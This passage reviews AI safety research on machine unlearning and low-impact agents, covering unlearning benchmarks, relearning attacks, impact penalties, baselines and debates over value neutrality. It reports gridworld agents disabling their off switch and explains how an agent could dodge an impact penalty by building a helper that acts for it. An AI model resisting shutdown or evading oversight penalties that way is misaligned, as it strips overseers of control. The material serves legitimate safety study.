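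| Objective | 1B model, forget 5% | 1B model, forget 10% | 3B model, forget 5% | 3B model, forget 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.55 → 0.61 | 0.57 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.65 | 0.38 → 0.61 |
| NPO | 0.54 → 0.67 | 0.69 → 0.69 | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.72 → 0.73 |
| RMU | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.69 → 0.70 | 0.72 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.72 |
| Retrained model | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Choi and colleagues describe spectral RMU as indistinguishable from the retrained model by their metrics when the 3B model forgets 5 per cent. The combined scores match, but spectral RMU scored 0.72 for removing memorised answers and 0.85 for privacy, while the retrained model scored 0.64 and 1.00. The combined score rises when a method forgets more than retraining would, so spectral RMU's extra forgetting made up for its weaker privacy.

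### Damage to related knowledge

The same study compared the objectives on Llama-3-8B-Instruct using RWKU, a benchmark for removing knowledge of famous people from a model. RWKU tests knowledge of the target, closely related "neighbour" knowledge that the model should keep, and general knowledge, which the study measured with MMLU exam questions.

| Objective | Step | Target (lower is better) | Neighbours | General |
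|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 69.1 | 81.9 | 62.9 |
| GradDiff | AdamW | 11.3 | 56.6 | 63.9 |
| GradDiff | Spectral | 14.6 | 65.4 | 63.8 |
| NPO | AdamW | 32.5 | 75.2 | 62.9 |
| NPO | Spectral | 20.3 | 73.3 | 62.8 |
| RMU | AdamW | 10.4 | 45.6 | 60.0 |
| RMU | Spectral | 9.2 | 58.8 | 60.9 |

RMU removed the most knowledge of the target and did the most damage to its neighbours. General knowledge barely changed under any method, so a retain test of exam questions would have missed nearly all of this damage. The spectral step reduced the damage for GradDiff and RMU, and mainly improved forgetting for NPO.

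However, RWKU has no retrained model to compare against. A model that had never read about a celebrity might also know less about the celebrity's films and colleagues, so the right neighbour score could be below 81.9. The table shows which method stays closest to the original model on related facts, but that may be the wrong aim, as the birthplace example shows.

### Recovery after further training

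An unlearned model may also regain what it lost after brief further training. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned their TOFU models on a tenth of the forget set and measured how easily the forgotten answers could be extracted. Extractability rose least under NPO, and under spectral NPO it stayed close to that of the retrained model throughout. It rose sharply under RMU with AdamW.

*PrivUn* (2026) includes the retain-set KL penalty in a similar comparison, using personal information from Enron emails. Direct questions retrieved 14.5 per cent of the information from the original model. For the unlearned models, the two rates reported at each stage were:

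| Method | Retrieved before fine-tuning | Retrieved after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| NPO with retain loss | 0.4% and 0.5% | 57.6% and 57.4% |
| NPO with retain-set KL | 12.2% and 13.1% | 64.6% and 64.6% |
| RMU | 0% and 0% | 18.3% and 20.3% |

The model forgot almost nothing under the KL penalty, as the birthplace example predicts for a strong penalty. RMU resisted recovery best, even though its fine-tuning lasted ten passes through the data instead of three. But it also greatly reduced the model's utility, with two of the three utility scores falling from 27.4 to 8.4 and from 36.4 to 9.5.

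*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the reverse order. After ten passes of fine-tuning on a mixture of forget and retain text, the recovery score was 0.999 for RMU and 0.820 for NPO. How well a method resists recovery evidently depends on how strongly researchers apply it and how much damage they accept.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for why unlearning is generally fragile. Existing methods mostly change a model's activations along the directions in which those activations already vary most, and further training easily reverses these changes. Changes along directions with less variation last longer.

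A more basic problem is that a model can match the retrained one's outputs and still relearn the removed material quickly. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the KL divergence was close to zero. By that measure, it had unlearned Korean almost perfectly. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only one.

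A randomly initialized network trained on the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the bilingual model's faster relearning must come from what remained in its weights. The bilingual model would pass a test of its outputs but fail one that allows further training.

Lee and colleagues turned the finding into a method. They suppress the unwanted skill, partly overwrite a copy of the model's weights with noise, and train that copy to imitate the suppressed model. At the method's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as a retrained one did, and producing it took 60 to 80 per cent of the compute.

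### The case against the retrained model

The obvious objection is that few developers can afford to retrain a frontier model after each deletion request, and outsiders often lack the training data. Yoon and colleagues reply that a definition can be right even when nobody can meet it exactly. They ask researchers to name the best available substitute, such as a smaller retrained model or a checkpoint saved before the model saw the forget set. Researchers with no substitute should claim only that the model no longer discloses the material.

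Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that no method using only gradients from the forget set can meet the standard, because such a method cannot account for the order in which the model learned its data. They prove this for linear regression with more weights than examples. If two models learned the same data in different orders, each step of gradient ascent on the forget set amplifies part of the difference between them. The squared gap in their predictions eventually grows at least in proportion to (1 + r)^(2t), where t is the number of steps and r is a positive constant. If r is 0.05, that factor reaches about 17,000 after 100 steps. Once this gap is large, at most one of the two models can be close to the retrained one.

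They found a similar effect in language models with 1 to 14 billion weights. Each model went through the same four stages of fine-tuning, with safety training placed first, second, third or last, and then unlearned the safety data. In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of refusals by 14.9 when safety training came first and by 2.9 when it came last. The proof does not cover methods that also use retain data, so it is an argument against one family of methods, not against the standard.

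A model retrained without dangerous material may still work out what was left out. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, point out that if the forget set holds a few examples of a behaviour and the retain set holds many more, retraining without the forget set changes almost nothing. They call the removal of particular examples "untraining", and use "unlearning" to mean matching a model trained without any example of the behaviour, including those that nobody put in the forget set.

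This wider reference answers the objection only if someone can identify all the relevant data. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that this is often impossible in practice, and that a general capability may not correspond to any particular subset of the training data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main training stage. The resulting models kept their unrelated abilities and resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the kind of text that had been removed, whereas several hundred steps or fewer can undo existing safeguards added after training.

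But the filtered models could still answer questions about the dangerous material when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, blocked this. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

Yoon and colleagues would say that the filtered models had met the standard, because unlearning is meant only to remove the influence of the data. If permitted sources contain the same information, a correctly unlearned model should still be able to give it. A developer who wants the model to withhold dangerous information wherever it comes from has a different goal, and needs a reference point based on the desired behaviour rather than on a model that was never trained on the data.

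## The view that change should be measured by what remains achievable

An agent's actions can damage the world even when its own weights stay the same. One way to identify which changes to the world matter is to count a change as large when it removes options. Breaking a vase is then a larger change than moving it to another shelf, because anyone can move the vase back but nobody can unbreak it.

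Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give a practical reason to preserve options. Designers often specify a reward function wrongly and correct it later, but the correction comes too late if a factory robot has already wrecked expensive equipment. A robot that keeps many goals achievable will probably keep the right one achievable too, even if nobody has yet specified it.

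### Comparing with a world in which the AI never ran

An earlier approach measured changes in the world itself. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) give an AI the utility function U = u − μR, where u rewards the task, R penalises impact and μ sets the weight of the penalty. They cap u but not R, so that success at the task cannot offset unlimited impact.

Their reference point is a world in which the AI never ran. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine that the signal that starts the AI passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI's impact is the difference between the future expected if the signal arrives and the future expected if it doesn't.

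One of their proposals, "twenty billion questions", describes the world by millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds with the same list of values, V, count as the same. The penalty is

R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | not X)|.

The hope is that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of these variables. Because R compares probabilities, effects that the AI cannot predict barely count. Suppose it serves a fickle voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and the change happens to swing a close election. The AI's impact is still low, because the choice of breakfast made neither result more likely in advance.

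This penalty is the largest-entry norm applied to probabilities, and it can be small even when the change is large. Suppose a million lists of values are equally likely without the AI, and a different million are equally likely with it. The future has changed completely, but R is only one in a million. The sum of absolute differences would be 2, its highest possible value. The largest-entry norm works better against an AI that steers the world towards one particular outcome. Armstrong and Levinstein note that softer versions of the norm could also work.

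They also suggest other measures. One takes a large set of utility functions and checks that learning whether the AI ran would barely change the expected value of any of them. Another is how much random data from the world 50 years later an investigator would need to tell whether the AI had run, with more data meaning lower impact. KL divergence fails here because a world in which the AI never ran has zero probability given that it did run, which makes the divergence infinite. Grouping worlds by their variables can avoid this, but only if every group is possible whether or not the AI ran.

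A low-impact AI may also be useless. A designer could start with a very high μ and reduce it until the AI does something helpful, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million harmless reductions could precede one that leads straight to dangerous behaviour. They therefore look for ways to permit particular effects. In one example, two AIs aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other supplies the vertical. Each acts as if the other were switched off, so it expects the laser to miss and its own answer to have little impact. Together they deflect the asteroid. This fails if either AI can observe that the other is running.

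### Three measures of lost options

Krakovna and colleagues give the agent the task reward minus β times a deviation d. Defining d involves two choices. One is the reference point, which they call the baseline, and the other is the deviation measure, which specifies how far the current state is from the baseline. They compare three deviation measures.

Let reach(x, y), the reachability of state y from state x, be the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ is a discount factor. If γ = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.729. Without discounting (γ = 1), reachability is the probability of ever reaching y.

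If s is the current state and b the baseline state, the measures are:

- Unreachability: 1 − reach(s, b).
- Relative reachability: the average, over all states y, of max(reach(b, y) − reach(s, y), 0).
- Attainable utility: the average, over a set of reward functions r, of |V_r(b) − V_r(s)|, where V_r(x) is the largest discounted total of r that the agent could collect from x.

All three depend on what the agent could do, whereas an occupancy measure records how often it actually visits each state.

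Suppose a room contains three vases, and nobody can repair a broken one. Each vase is either intact or broken, so the room has eight possible configurations. The baseline is the room with every vase intact, and reachability is undiscounted.

| Vases broken | Configurations still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
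| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |

Under unreachability, an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking the others. Under relative reachability, the penalty grows with each broken vase, but by less each time. In a room with a hundred vases, the penalty would still be 0.5 for breaking one and just under 1 for breaking all of them. Attainable utility could penalize each vase equally. If it used three reward functions, each worth 1 as long as the agent can keep a particular vase intact, the penalties for breaking one, two and three vases would be 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that relative reachability could also weight some states more heavily than others, perhaps based on human feedback, although whether any weighting can be neutral about values is disputed.

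### Baselines and bad incentives

Krakovna and colleagues tested the three measures with three baselines in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. They trained each agent 20 times and scored it on a scale hidden from the agent, where 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one.

The starting-state baseline compares the world with how it was when the agent began. In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry diner while the agent walks to a goal. Once the diner eats the sushi, every state that contains the dish becomes unreachable. To avoid being penalised for this, agents using the relative reachability or attainable utility measures took the dish off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. These agents scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so the penalties made behaviour worse here. The unreachability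 measure caused no interference, but only because the agent could never return to the starting state, so the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did.

The inaction baseline compares the world with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing since the start. This removes the incentive to interfere, because the diner eats the sushi in both worlds. But in the Vase world, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would otherwise carry it to destruction. The intact vase is a lasting difference from the baseline, and many agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. Undiscounted relative reachability avoided it when it counted only decreases, because the agent can always put a rescued vase back on the belt and so has lost no options.

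The stepwise inaction baseline compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing at that step. It penalizes the agent once for each effect, at the time it acts, so offsetting the effect later does not reduce the penalty. Comparing only the immediate results would miss delayed effects, such as a vase breaking two steps after the agent places it on a conveyor belt. To include these effects, the method also compares how the world would develop after each choice if the agent then did nothing.

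In the Box world, the agent must push a box out of its way. The shorter route pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. The longer route pushes it sideways, which is safer but still leaves the agent on the other side of the box, unable to restore the exact starting arrangement. The unreachability measure gives both routes the maximum penalty, so the agent took the shorter one.

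| World and undesired behaviour | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: taking the diner's dish | Relative reachability and attainable utility fail | All pass | All pass |
| Vase: putting the rescued vase back | All pass | Five of eight variants fail, and one has mixed results | All pass |
| Box: pushing the box into a corner | Unreachability fails | Unreachability fails | Unreachability fails |

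The researchers tuned β for each test by trying eight values and keeping the one with the best hidden score. A designer who did not already know which behaviour was safe could not do this. The agents also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing.

Doing nothing is not always harmless, either. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If it stopped acting at any moment, the car would crash and any coffee in it would spill anyway, so a stepwise inaction baseline would not penalise the agent for spilling the coffee.

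### The off-switch test

Krakovna and colleagues also tested whether the penalties affect an agent's willingness to let people switch it off. In this world, the episode ends before the agent reaches its goal unless it disables an off switch. The results depended on whether the measure counted only decreases in what the agent could achieve or counted increases as well:

| Measure | Starting state | Inaction |
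|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Left switch alone | Left switch alone |
| Relative reachability, decreases only | Left switch alone | Disabled switch |
| Relative reachability, all changes | Left switch alone | Left switch alone |
| Attainable utility, decreases only | Left switch alone | Disabled switch |
| Attainable utility, all changes | Left switch alone | Left switch alone |

An agent that does nothing gets switched off and can then achieve almost nothing, so disabling its off switch mostly adds options compared with doing nothing. Suppose there are ten states, "off" and nine others. The agent can reach only "off" if it does nothing, and only the other nine if it disables the switch. A measure that counts only decreases in reachability gives disabling the switch a penalty of 0.1, because one state in ten has become unreachable. A measure that counts all changes gives it a penalty of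 1, because the reachability of all ten states has changed.

Undiscounted relative reachability that penalizes only decreases was the one inaction-baseline variant that reliably passed the Sushi, Vase and Box tests, but it failed this test.

The result has limits. Krakovna and colleagues had no stepwise inaction results for this world, because their method assumed a deterministic environment. They also report that the pattern did not hold in another off-switch test, in which interruption left the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. Counting all changes also penalises improvements, so an agent that gives people or itself useful new options may receive as large a penalty as one that destroys old ones.

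### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues developed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which counts all changes and uses the stepwise inaction baseline. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent could collect under auxiliary reward i if it takes action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent's reward is the task reward minus λ · penalty / scale, where

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

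scale = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten multiplies both sums by ten, so it does not affect the agent's behaviour. Scaling also makes λ easier to interpret. When the agent reaches its goal and the episode ends, it can no longer collect auxiliary reward, so the penalty equals the scale. If the task is worth 1, the agent receives 1 − λ for finishing, so it never finishes if λ is above 1.

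Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary rewards at random, so the rewards contained no information about which side effects matter. They normally used 30, but five were enough in the world with the box. They attribute this to correlation between the values of different goals. For example, a box wedged in a corner makes many goals harder to achieve at once.

They compared AUP with several variants in five gridworlds, including versions of the box, vase and off-switch tests:

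| Agent | Box in corner | Bumping into a person | Off switch | Offsetting | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without a world model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, decreases only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
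| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

In this comparison, relative reachability used the inaction baseline and counted only decreases. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tests with AUP's choices, so the results in the table reflect those choices more than the difference between reachability and utility.

The version without a world model failed the off-switch test because it compared outcomes only one step ahead. After one step of inaction, the agent's best plan for most auxiliary rewards is to disable the switch on the next step, so waiting appears to lose little reward. Turner and colleagues calculate that, for an auxiliary reward of 1 per step for staying on, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 instead of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their setting of γ = 0.996. Full AUP avoids this by modelling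 several steps of inaction after each choice.

In both studies, counting only decreases led agents to disable the switch. With the starting-state baseline, Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the switch alone, but Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it unless λ was above 1.

### From gridworlds to a larger game

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earned rewards for adding or removing cells of certain colours. A hidden score measured how far the green cells ended up from the pattern they would have formed without the agent.

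Random rewards like those in the gridworlds would have been too hard to learn in such a large world. The researchers instead used a single auxiliary reward, the output of a small network trained to compress views of the game into one number. The table compares AUP with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects with AUP | Task reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Add cells, simple world | 28% | Higher |
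| Remove cells | About 75% | About equal |
| Add cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Add cells, new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

An agent with a simpler penalty, based on the number of cells that differed from the start, caused fewer side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks but earned less reward. Little changed in those worlds unless the agent changed it, so distance from the start was close to the hidden score. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward.

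These results are good evidence that AUP can work without a complete list of states. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar settings, because the main tests used the same worlds as training. In a separate test with a new world in every episode, AUP still caused fewer side effects than the agent without a penalty. Very high values of λ made the agent stop moving.

### The helper objection

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong objects that an agent capable of building other agents might satisfy AUP without limiting its impact. Suppose an agent wants to press a blue button, and its only auxiliary reward is for pressing a red one. Under stepwise inaction, the penalty is zero whenever the agent does nothing. The agent can therefore build a helper robot, then do nothing while the helper carries out the agent's plans.

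Only building the helper could incur a penalty, and the agent can avoid that penalty too by programming the helper to stand still for its first two turns and then act without restriction. When it activates the helper, the agent could still walk to the red button as quickly as before, so its measured ability has not changed.

Looking further ahead does not fully solve the problem. If the penalty assumes that the agent will follow some policy other than inaction, the agent can tell the helper to preserve the agent's abilities as long as the agent follows that policy, and to act freely otherwise. If the penalty assumes inaction throughout, the helper cannot distinguish the assumed behaviour from what the agent really does. The penalty then works like an inaction baseline from the moment the helper exists.

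With an inaction baseline, an agent can use a helper to avoid a penalty for gaining abilities, but not a penalty for losing them. The agent is penalised for approaching the red button, because it could then press the button more easily. An independent helper can walk past the button without causing a penalty, because this does not affect what the agent itself could do. But if the agent gives the helper its only pair of legs, it can no longer reach the button and is penalised. Armstrong therefore thinks that helpers undermine attainable utility, which is meant to limit an agent's power, much more than relative reachability, which is meant to preserve its options.

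This makes the off-switch result harder to use. Penalising gains kept agents from disabling the switch, but a helper can avoid that penalty. A helper cannot avoid a penalty on losses only, but that penalty gave agents no reason to leave the switch alone.

One reply is that the example has only one auxiliary reward, and that with a larger set, a helper would have to keep the agent's ability constant for every reward. Armstrong accepts that this adds constraints, but argues that a more capable agent also has more ways to satisfy them.

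Designers could also try to count a helper's abilities as the agent's own. This requires defining a helper, and a boulder rolling towards the blue button could do the same job as a robot. An agent may not need a separate object. If it disables its own ability to turn, it can walk past the red button without ever becoming able to press it.

Another proposed repair uses the task reward as the auxiliary reward and penalises the agent for becoming better able to earn it. Building a helper that makes the agent more successful would then increase the penalty. But the agent could program the helper to lose one turn if it is finished on time and none if it is finished a turn late. Building the helper and pausing would then have the same expected value at each step, so the penalty would be zero. This version of AUP would also stop protecting vases unrelated to the task.

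The objection applies less to measures of the world's actual state. Twenty billion questions, for example, penalises a predictable change in the stock exchange whether the agent or its helper causes it.

### Low impact as one of several objectives

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) combines an impact penalty with four other objectives. The agent's objectives, in descending order of weight, are to wait for human approval, keep the off switch usable, tell the truth, have a low impact, and do the task. The weights differ enough that success at the task cannot compensate for failing at the others.

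The low-impact objective is a version of AUP for an agent that is uncertain about the state of the world:

penalty = average over auxiliary utilities u of |E_b[u] − E_b′[u]|,

where b is the agent's belief before it acts, b′ is its belief afterwards, and E is the expected value under that belief. If the agent thinks there is a 0.95 probability that a safety device works before an action and a 0.60 probability afterwards, that device adds 0.35 before averaging.

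This differs from the original AUP in two ways. First, its auxiliary utilities score states directly, so a utility measures an ability only if it describes one, such as whether people can still use the off switch. Second, it compares the outcome with an unchanged world, not with how the world would have developed had the agent done nothing. In the Sushi world, it would therefore count the diner's meal as a change, which is how the starting-state baseline led to interference.

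Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, every optimal policy meets the first four objectives. Another theorem covers games with many rounds and agents that create sub-agents, and bounds the probability of failure when the agent learns its objectives imperfectly. Its conditions are severe because, combined with the ordering of the weights, they require a discount factor γ below 1/9, so a reward one step away counts for less than a ninth of an immediate one. The bound also grows quickly with the number of rounds. At γ = 0.1, ten rounds multiply the error by about 1.1 billion, apart from a constant that depends on the weights.

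The theorem deals with helpers by assuming that creating a sub-agent is an identifiable action and that every sub-agent inherits the same objectives. These assumptions exclude Armstrong's robot but not the boulder. Nayebi also says that extending the impact measure to tool-using agents that work for hours is an open problem.

### Whether software agents can undo their actions

AI agents that edit files, send messages and book flights operate in systems with far too many states to list. Several papers from 2026 use the simpler test of whether someone could undo a particular action. None of these papers calculates relative reachability or attainable utility for a working agent.

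Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five reversibility classes. They applied these to 536 tools that agents can use:

| Class | Meaning | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect on outside systems | 333 |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | 31 |
| R2 | A further action can compensate at a known, limited cost | 18 |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
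| R4 | Nobody can reverse or compensate for the effect | 115 |

A change counts as R1 only if the agent has a full record of the earlier state and permission to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public message does not qualify, because people may already have read it. The counts are provisional, because when one of the two researchers reviewed 148 ratings with AI assistance, only 75 matched the original class, and 67 moved to a higher one.

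*Revisable by Design* (2026) uses a similar classification to give each task a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1. It treats this ratio as a property of the task, determined by the available tools and known before the agent starts. Waghmare and Sufi's experiments suggest that the tool alone does not determine whether an action can be reversed. After an agent closed a browser tab containing an unsaved plain-text draft, reopening the tab recovered the text in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari.

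Tests with files revealed a problem similar to interference. If a colleague edits a file after the agent does, restoring the agent's saved copy returns the file to its starting state but erases the colleague's work. A method that merged the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's if the two were in separate paragraphs, but left the decision to a person if they overlapped.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses reversibility to block actions before they happen. The system looks up possible inverse actions in a hand-written database and scores from 0 to 1 how well they would undo a proposed action. A sequence receives the score of its least reversible step, and the system blocks anything below 0.80. A sequence with one irreversible step therefore gets the same score as a sequence with five, just as unreachability gives the same penalty for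 one broken vase as for three.

Kang and colleagues tested it on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, using six language models. Average task reward rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on airline tasks, but the reward for gpt-oss-120B on retail tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Kang and colleagues caution that task reward does not directly measure prevented harm, so the study gives a better estimate of how much blocking actions reduces task performance than of how much harm it prevents.

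Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval rules to 2,158 recorded runs of agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their rules would have required approval before that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a rule based on whether an action reads or writes data. Across 1,209 harmless runs, their rules would have led to 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 for the read/write rule. All 11 extra detections came from treating web page visits as a possible way to leak data. The recordings cannot show whether a person would have refused the requests, or what the agents would have done next.

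## The view that no distance is neutral about values

Relative reachability averages over states, so a designer first has to decide which differences make two states distinct. Attainable utility preservation averages over reward functions, and the designer has to choose which ones to include. Several researchers have concluded that nobody can usefully measure the size of a change without first judging what matters.

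### Why a measure must ignore most changes

If a measure counted every physical detail, every plan would have an enormous impact. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, described the effects of switching on a computer in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, an online discussion that Turner started to collect objections. Heat from the machine moves air molecules, which alters later weather. People who wait for a program to finish go on to meet different people and have different children.

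A usable distance measure has to leave out most details, and the choice of which to keep can reverse how it ranks two actions. Suppose 1,000 yes-or-no features describe a room. One records whether a vase is intact, and the other 999 describe the air. Walking across the room changes 600 air features, while tipping over the vase changes 50 air features and the vase feature. If every feature counts equally, the walk scores 0.6 and tipping over the vase scores 0.051. If only the vase feature counts, the walk scores 0 and tipping over the vase scores 1. Physics gives no reason to prefer either set of features.

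The problem remains even if the list includes only large objects. Naiff and Goel repeat an example from Armstrong in which an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced. Naiff and Goel conclude that a concept of low impact must come from human values.

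In the discussion thread, Krakovna considered two other ways to filter out irrelevant detail. An agent that cannot perceive air molecules would treat all their arrangements as the same, much as people do, but it might also fail to notice poisonous gas. A designer could instead penalise only effects that are easy to predict, much as people blame each other only for predictable effects, but that might encourage an agent to cause unpredictable ones deliberately.

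Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe an agent whose surroundings react strongly to small disturbances. If the impact penalty is heavy, the agent does nothing, because even ordinary movement counts as a large change. If the penalty is light enough to let the agent act, it may not prevent serious harm. Better prediction makes this worse, since the agent foresees more of the differences its actions will make. People don't mind if a robot's movements change the weather slightly, but they would mind if those movements caused a hurricane. Both effects come from the same chaotic process, and Lindner and colleagues leave it to the deviation measure to distinguish them.

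They also point out that a penalty on change substitutes reasonably well for all the instructions about the environment that a designer failed to write down, but only because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. That assumption fails in a burning building, where the present state is a poor guide to what anyone wants.

Choosing the reference point requires similar judgements about values. In one example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and wind through the open door will knock over a vase. A stepwise inaction baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door afterwards. But the designer does not want the agent to reverse every earlier action, such as by putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt. Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent should undo changes that were only a means to the task and keep those that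 were its purpose, which requires the agent to know why someone set the task.

### Turner's account of impact

Turner agrees that distance between states of the world is the wrong thing to measure. On Turner's account, an event has an impact on someone if it changes how well that person can get what they want, so impact happens to agents.

Turner gives the example of a robot from a planet whose inhabitants value only collections of pebbles. If all their pebbles turned to obsidian, the robot would lose everything it cared about, while a person on Earth would be unaffected. News of humans suffering torture on a distant planet would horrify the person and leave the robot indifferent. An asteroid hitting Earth would matter to both of them if they were there, because a dead agent cannot pursue any goal. Turner uses "value impact" for effects that matter only to agents with particular goals, and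 "objective impact" for effects that matter to agents with almost any goal.

Other examples are meant to separate a person's sense of impact from their picture of the physical world. A $20,000 bonus would feel just as important to someone who had temporarily forgotten what anything is made of. But someone who reads a physics textbook and decides that love cannot exist because there are only particles may no longer know what is important, even though nothing outside them has changed.

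Turner also compares rotating a distant, unreachable shell of the universe with ruining the Earth except for what one person needs to survive. If the shell has two positions and the Earth has 100 possible conditions, there are 200 states. Rotating the shell permanently rules out the 100 states with its old position, so undiscounted relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.5. Ruining the Earth leaves it stuck in one condition and rules out 99 states, for a penalty of 0.495. The rotation therefore gets the larger penalty, even though someone who cares only about the Earth loses nothing from it.

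These examples make a good case about how people judge importance, but they don't give engineers a measure they could use, because the account refers to what the affected people really want, which nobody has written down. Attainable utility preservation uses other rewards as substitutes and measures what the agent can attain instead of what people can. Turner expected even random rewards to work for advanced agents, because gaining great power makes almost any goal easier and being unable to act makes almost any goal harder.

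Krakovna doubted this and argued in the thread that random rewards would mostly favour particular arrangements of air molecules. If a reward adds up the 1,000 features of the room with random weights, and the features vary independently and equally, the vase accounts for about a thousandth of the reward's variation. Turner replied that the version meant for the real world scores the agent's observations and doesn't require a description of the world's state.

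After further discussion, Krakovna concluded that the right level of detail still matters. A reward for having a vase in the room stays the same if a finer description distinguishes blue vases from green ones. A random reward based on the finer description may value the two colours differently, so repainting a vase would count as an impact. To avoid this, a designer has to know which differences the true reward ignores. The success of random rewards in gridworlds does not answer this objection, because the gridworlds' designers had already left out everything except the agent and a few objects.

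### The value-neutrality dilemma

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gave the best-known version of the objection in a 2019 newsletter, which a participant quoted in the thread. He thinks it is hard for a measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the AI do useful things.

A measure that doesn't have to be useful can easily be neutral and safe, for example by giving the same prohibitive penalty to every action except doing nothing. A useful measure has to permit some plans, so the order in which it ranks them matters. Suppose a neutral measure gives a score of 5 to a helpful plan that alters the weather and 3 to a plan that kills everyone in a city. Any limit that permits the first plan also permits the second, and multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change that. To permit only the helpful plan, the designer has to weight deaths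 more heavily than changes to the weather, and the measure is then no longer neutral.

Shah has not proved that every neutral measure must fail in this way. Turner replied that researchers had wrongly thought earlier problems with impact measures were insoluble, and that failing to see a solution is weak evidence that none exists. Shah's argument still means that anyone who proposes a neutral measure has to explain why it would rank plans correctly.

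A designer could avoid part of the dilemma by trying to prevent only catastrophic side effects, which Wei Dai argued in the thread is the aim of attainable utility preservation. An AI built this way might still cause lesser harms, so people could not safely use it for ordinary work such as inventing a better widget. They would have to reserve it for goals important enough to justify those harms, such as reducing the risk of human extinction.

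Giving up neutrality could also make an impact measure less useful. Turner originally required an impact measure to be independent of values, because the measure is most useful if attempts to teach an AI human values fail. A measure that depends on the same teaching could fail at the same time. Filan raised the opposite worry, that if people supplied enough information about their values to make an impact measure work, designers could use that information directly and wouldn't need the measure.

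### Replies to the dilemma

In a 2021 interview on Filan's podcast AXRP, Krakovna agreed that a measure independent of values probably cannot be useful, but did not think neutrality was very important. In the earlier thread, Krakovna had proposed asking instead whether designing an impact measure is easier than teaching an AI human values in general.

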